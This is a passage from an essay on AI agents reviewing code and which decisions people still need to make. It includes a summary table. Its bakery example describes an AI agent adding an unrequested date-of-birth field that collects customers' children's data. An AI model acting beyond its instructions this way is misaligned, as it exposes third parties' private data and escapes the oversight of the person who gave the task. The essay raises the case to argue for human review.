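Monperrus would still have people make some decisions, including those about high-risk changes, new designs for a whole system, and regulated code for which a named person must answer. He considers the objection that code changes can affect privacy and fairness, and replies that such matters belong in the requirements people write beforehand and in monitoring after release, not in routine review. Reviewing agents can also flag uncertain or risky changes for a person.

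He is right that people can often decide such matters better before the work starts than while reading hundreds of lines of code. But silent choices are the ones the requirements don't mention. The baker asked for a site that takes cake orders, and the agent that added a date of birth field wasn't uncertain about anything. A second agent trained on similar websites could easily consider the field normal too. Monitoring would reveal the problem only after the data leaked.

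What a check can settle depends on whether someone has already chosen the standard.

| Choice | What an automated check can do | What a person still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a cake | Reject a price that the customer's browser has altered | Nothing |
| Pale grey text | Measure the contrast | Whether readability matters more than the look |
| Care summary | Swap the gender and compare the results | What the summary should include |
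| Evaluation of a course | Run the analysis with and without dropouts | Whose results the firm wants to know about |
| Recipients of a school letter | Confirm that everyone on the list received it | Who belongs on the list |
| Old orders | Find records with no deletion date | How long to keep them |

As the rows for the care summary and the course show, automation is best at repeating a task with one thing changed, far more often than a person could, and at finding patterns that no reader of a single result would notice. If the agent can then tell the personnel manager that the course's benefit disappears when the analysis includes the dropouts, she can make the decision in a minute.

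The person who gave the instruction isn't always the right one to make these decisions. The baker can decide whether birthday reminders are good for business, but the birthdays are her customers' children's. She could have the agent make the birthday field optional and add a line explaining what it is for, so that each family can decide whether to fill it in.
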